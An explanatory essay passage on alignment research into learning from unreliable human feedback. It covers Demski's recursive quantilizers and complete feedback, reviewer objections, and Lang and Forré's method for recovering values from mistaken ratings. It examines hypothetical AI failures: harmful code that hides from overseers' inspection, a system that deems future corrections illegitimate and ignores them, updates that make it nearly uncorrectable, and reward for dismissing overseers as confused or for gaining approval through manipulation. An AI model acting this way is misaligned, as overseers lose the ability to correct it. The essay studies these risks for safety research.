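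A system can also settle on a bad result. In a much simplified version, packages are either careful or careless, and a new package is careful if at least two of its three parents are. If 60% of the packages are careful at the start, 99.8% are careful after six rounds. If 40% are careful at the start, only 0.2% are. By then both populations have almost stopped changing, and the procedure provides no way to tell which is better. Even six rounds require 3⁶, or 729, starting packages for a single action.

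Demski reports two main failures. First, the design makes almost no progress on reinterpretation, because the way it translates feedback into updates is fixed. If the system later learns that "weird" meant bad, its earlier updates on that word don't change. Second, feedback may be unable to correct the starting distribution. Harmful packages at the start could select innocent-looking successors with subtle bugs and then disappear, so overseers who inspect the final population would never find them. Demski's only remedy is to assign probabilities directly to stationary distributions, but he doesn't know how to work with those without running the possibly harmful code that leads to them.

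*Recursive Quantilizers II* corrects some problems in the formal model and raises doubts about whether quantilizers are the right starting point. One suggested repair is to use them only for small improvements to an already good system, which requires only that catastrophic changes be rare near that system. Somebody would then have to build the good system by other means.

### Letting the trainer correct anything

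In a later post in his series *Pointing at Normativity*, Demski uses the betting market of logical induction to describe what he calls complete feedback. Feedback is complete if the trainer can add any trader to that market, including one that cancels another trader's bets.

In reinforcement learning, overseers can only give rewards. Any rewards they choose fit the hypothesis "good means whatever the overseers will reward," so rewards can't count against it. With complete feedback, overseers could bet against that hypothesis directly.

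The system would follow all past feedback but wouldn't have to trust all the feedback it expects to receive. Demski wants it to learn which feedback is legitimate and to discount any that it could get only by manipulating people. But such a system might wrongly judge future corrections illegitimate and change itself to ignore them. He leaves open whether a design can avoid both this danger and the incentive to manipulate people, and he presents complete feedback as necessary but not sufficient for safety.

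A commenter objected that a system continually trained towards accurate predictions may find ways around any edit that makes its predictions less accurate. Earlier in the exchange, Demski had pointed out that predictions affect the world when people act on them, and that training for accuracy can't rule out a system that uses its predictions to steer events.

### Objections from reviewers and commenters

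In 2021 Jérémy, with support from Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, reviewed the agenda in the style of an academic peer review. He doubted the language example, because journalism and fiction follow different norms and share no single ideal of usage. (When a commenter raised the related point that language changes, Demski answered that people's considered view of correct usage would probably include letting it change.) Jérémy also complained that Demski never defines "feedback" or "process" and doesn't argue in the original post that its requirements are critical for safety, though Jérémy said a later post supplies those arguments.

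His most important objections concern the regress. Learning what feedback means restates the problem, since the feedback used to learn the meaning is also unreliable. Collapsing all the levels into one works only if the higher levels hold a finite amount of useful information. A level that accepts feedback about itself stops the regress, but the result depends heavily on where it starts, and different self-examining systems may reach different conclusions, as happens with the careful and careless packages.

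Another commenter questioned whether people can give good feedback at high levels, because in the abstract they often miss considerations that would be obvious in a concrete case. He also thought that a system with a decent notion of being helpful might do well enough without learning at every level. That seems right for ordinary errors, but such a notion may fail if the system searches hard for flaws in it.

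John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, proposed starting by assuming that somebody is trying to communicate. His example comes from Codenames, a game in which one player gives a one-word hint for several words. Taken literally, the hint "blue" fits both the pair "sky" and "sapphire" and the pair "sky" and "water". But a player who meant "sky" and "water" would more likely have said something like "weather". If 50% of players who mean the first pair would say "blue" and 10% of those who mean the second would, the first pair has an 83% chance of being right. Likewise, an overseer who calls advice "acceptable" when she could have said "good" probably has reservations.

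Wentworth's system would condition on the fact that the overseer chose her message to convey her values, using a rough model of how people choose. It could even treat its own source code as a message, and so recognise a programming error as something its designers didn't mean. Demski agreed that his own design lacked any such idea, but objected that Wentworth's builds in one model of communication that the system could never get beyond. He thought treating the source code as a message might overcome this, but would be very difficult. Wentworth largely agreed, and said there was essentially no theory showing that a system could outgrow its first model of communication.

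### Recovering values from mistaken ratings

Lang and Forré work out mathematically one way to reinterpret feedback. In an early experiment they cite, evaluators watched videos of a simulated robot hand and sometimes approved because the hand seemed to be holding a ball, when it was only in front of the ball. If the trainer knew that the evaluators believed the hand was holding the ball, their approval would be evidence that they value grasping, and training could reward real grasping.

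In their model, people care about a set of features $\omega$, such as whether a program works. The true value of a behaviour $\xi$ and the rating of an observation $o$ are

$$G(\xi) = \sum_\omega \lambda_\omega(\xi)\,R_\omega, \qquad G_O(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega.$$

$R_\omega$ is how much the evaluator values a feature, $\lambda$ is how strongly the feature is really present, and $\epsilon$ is how strongly the evaluator believes it is present. The trainer knows $\lambda$, $\epsilon$ and the ratings, and has to recover $G$ from them.

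Suppose an evaluator rates a program 1 because it seems to work, without noticing that it has a security flaw. If she never recognises a flaw in any program she rates, her ratings are consistent with any value for security flaws, even a positive one. Suppose she then sees another working program with an obvious security flaw and rates it −4. Together, the two ratings imply that she values working code at 1 and a security flaw at −5.

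| Program | What she believes | Her rating | Recovered value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Works, hidden flaw | It works | 1 | −4 |
| Works, obvious flaw | It works but has a flaw | −4 | −4 |

The trainer can now correct the first rating from 1 to −4, although she never discovers her mistake. Waiting for her verdicts to stop changing wouldn't have produced this correction.

Let $\mathcal{V}$ be the set of feature values that the trainer considers possible. Lang and Forré prove that the true value $G$ is recoverable exactly when any two members of $\mathcal{V}$ that would produce the same ratings also assign the same value to every possible behaviour. This condition holds if the true features of every behaviour are a weighted sum of features that the evaluator believed she saw in some set of observations. She can be wrong about many cases, but she must sometimes recognise every kind of fault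 that matters. Prior knowledge can make up for missing evidence. In another of their examples, a child's ratings of four stories reveal how much she likes each of four features, but three stories are enough if the trainer knows that her liking for scariness is exactly the opposite of her liking for moral lessons.

The trainer will rarely know $\epsilon$ exactly. Lang and Forré therefore allow a more flexible model that "covers" the true one, meaning it can reproduce every combination of values and ratings that the true model allows. If the flexible model also satisfies the recovery condition, any feature values that fit the ratings give the right $G$. However, a more flexible model may leave more ambiguity.

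Lang and Forré suggest building such a model from the internal representations of a very capable AI system, which would stand in for $\lambda$. An earlier version of the system, or the same version told to think like a typical evaluator, would stand in for $\epsilon$. The trainer would fit a linear function to the ratings using the weaker representations, then apply it to the stronger ones. This requires the imitated evaluator to miss what people miss, which they call the most speculative part of the proposal and don't test.

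Their theorem also depends on a belief model that stays fixed while it corrects the ratings. If the system had to learn that model from the same ratings, it couldn't tell an evaluator who missed the flaw from one who saw it and didn't mind.

### When the interpretation becomes the loophole

Suppose a system starts out 90% confident that some advice is good and assigns a 10% chance that its overseers are confused about this kind of advice. Overseers who understand the advice object 10% of the time if it is good and 90% of the time if it is bad. Confused overseers object 90% of the time either way. The overseers now object repeatedly, each time independently.

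| Objections | Chance that the advice is good | Chance that the overseers are confused |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 10% |
| 1 | 64% | 36% |
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 20 | 47% | 53% |

More objections will never lower the first figure below 47%. This system has followed Bayes' rule exactly and has no motive to protect its advice, yet its own updates have made it almost impossible to correct.

Feedback about the interpretation works much better. Suppose the overseers then approve a similar piece of advice that everyone knows is good. Confused overseers would do that only 10% of the time, so the chance that the disputed advice is good drops from 47% to about 10%. But this test needs a case whose answer nobody currently disputes, and that answer has to stay fixed at least for a while. The system could also switch to the narrower hypothesis that the overseers are confused only about the disputed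 advice.

The danger is greater if the system's reward depends on its own interpretation of the overseers' comments. Suppose its advice earns 0.2 if it takes the comments literally and 0.9 if it decides the overseers misunderstood the advice, while better advice would earn 0.4. Training would then favour deciding that the overseers misunderstood over improving the advice.

A designer could train a separate interpreter only to predict feedback accurately. Demski points out in a comment that this risks the opposite error. The most accurate predictions may come from assuming that people's feedback defines their values, in which case approval gained by manipulation counts as real approval. He would have overseers give feedback against that assumption, but the system has to interpret this feedback too. He therefore hopes for what he calls a basin of attraction, a range of starting points from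 which the system's interpretations improve. He adds that overseers would need powerful tools for seeing how the system reasons. He also warns that even an unlikely hypothesis can do harm if the system has to run it as a program to evaluate it.

A theorem could answer the worry by describing such a range and bounding the number of corrections needed to overturn any wrong interpretation within it. It would also have to show that the process isn't riggable, so that the system can't expect to gain by steering its own interpretation. Demski says he wants a learning theory with bounds on errors of this kind, but he doesn't have one.

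An experiment could give two copies of a model the same ambiguous comments from overseers and reward them for opposite readings, such as taking "weird" to mean unusual or to mean bad. The experimenters would then ask both copies to interpret new comments that overseers had privately explained. If each copy favoured the reading it had been rewarded for, reward would be biasing its interpretations. If both matched the explanations equally well, and more capable models did too, there would be less reason to worry about this bias. The experimenters should also let overseers revise their explanations, and check whether both copies accept revisions that reduce their reward.
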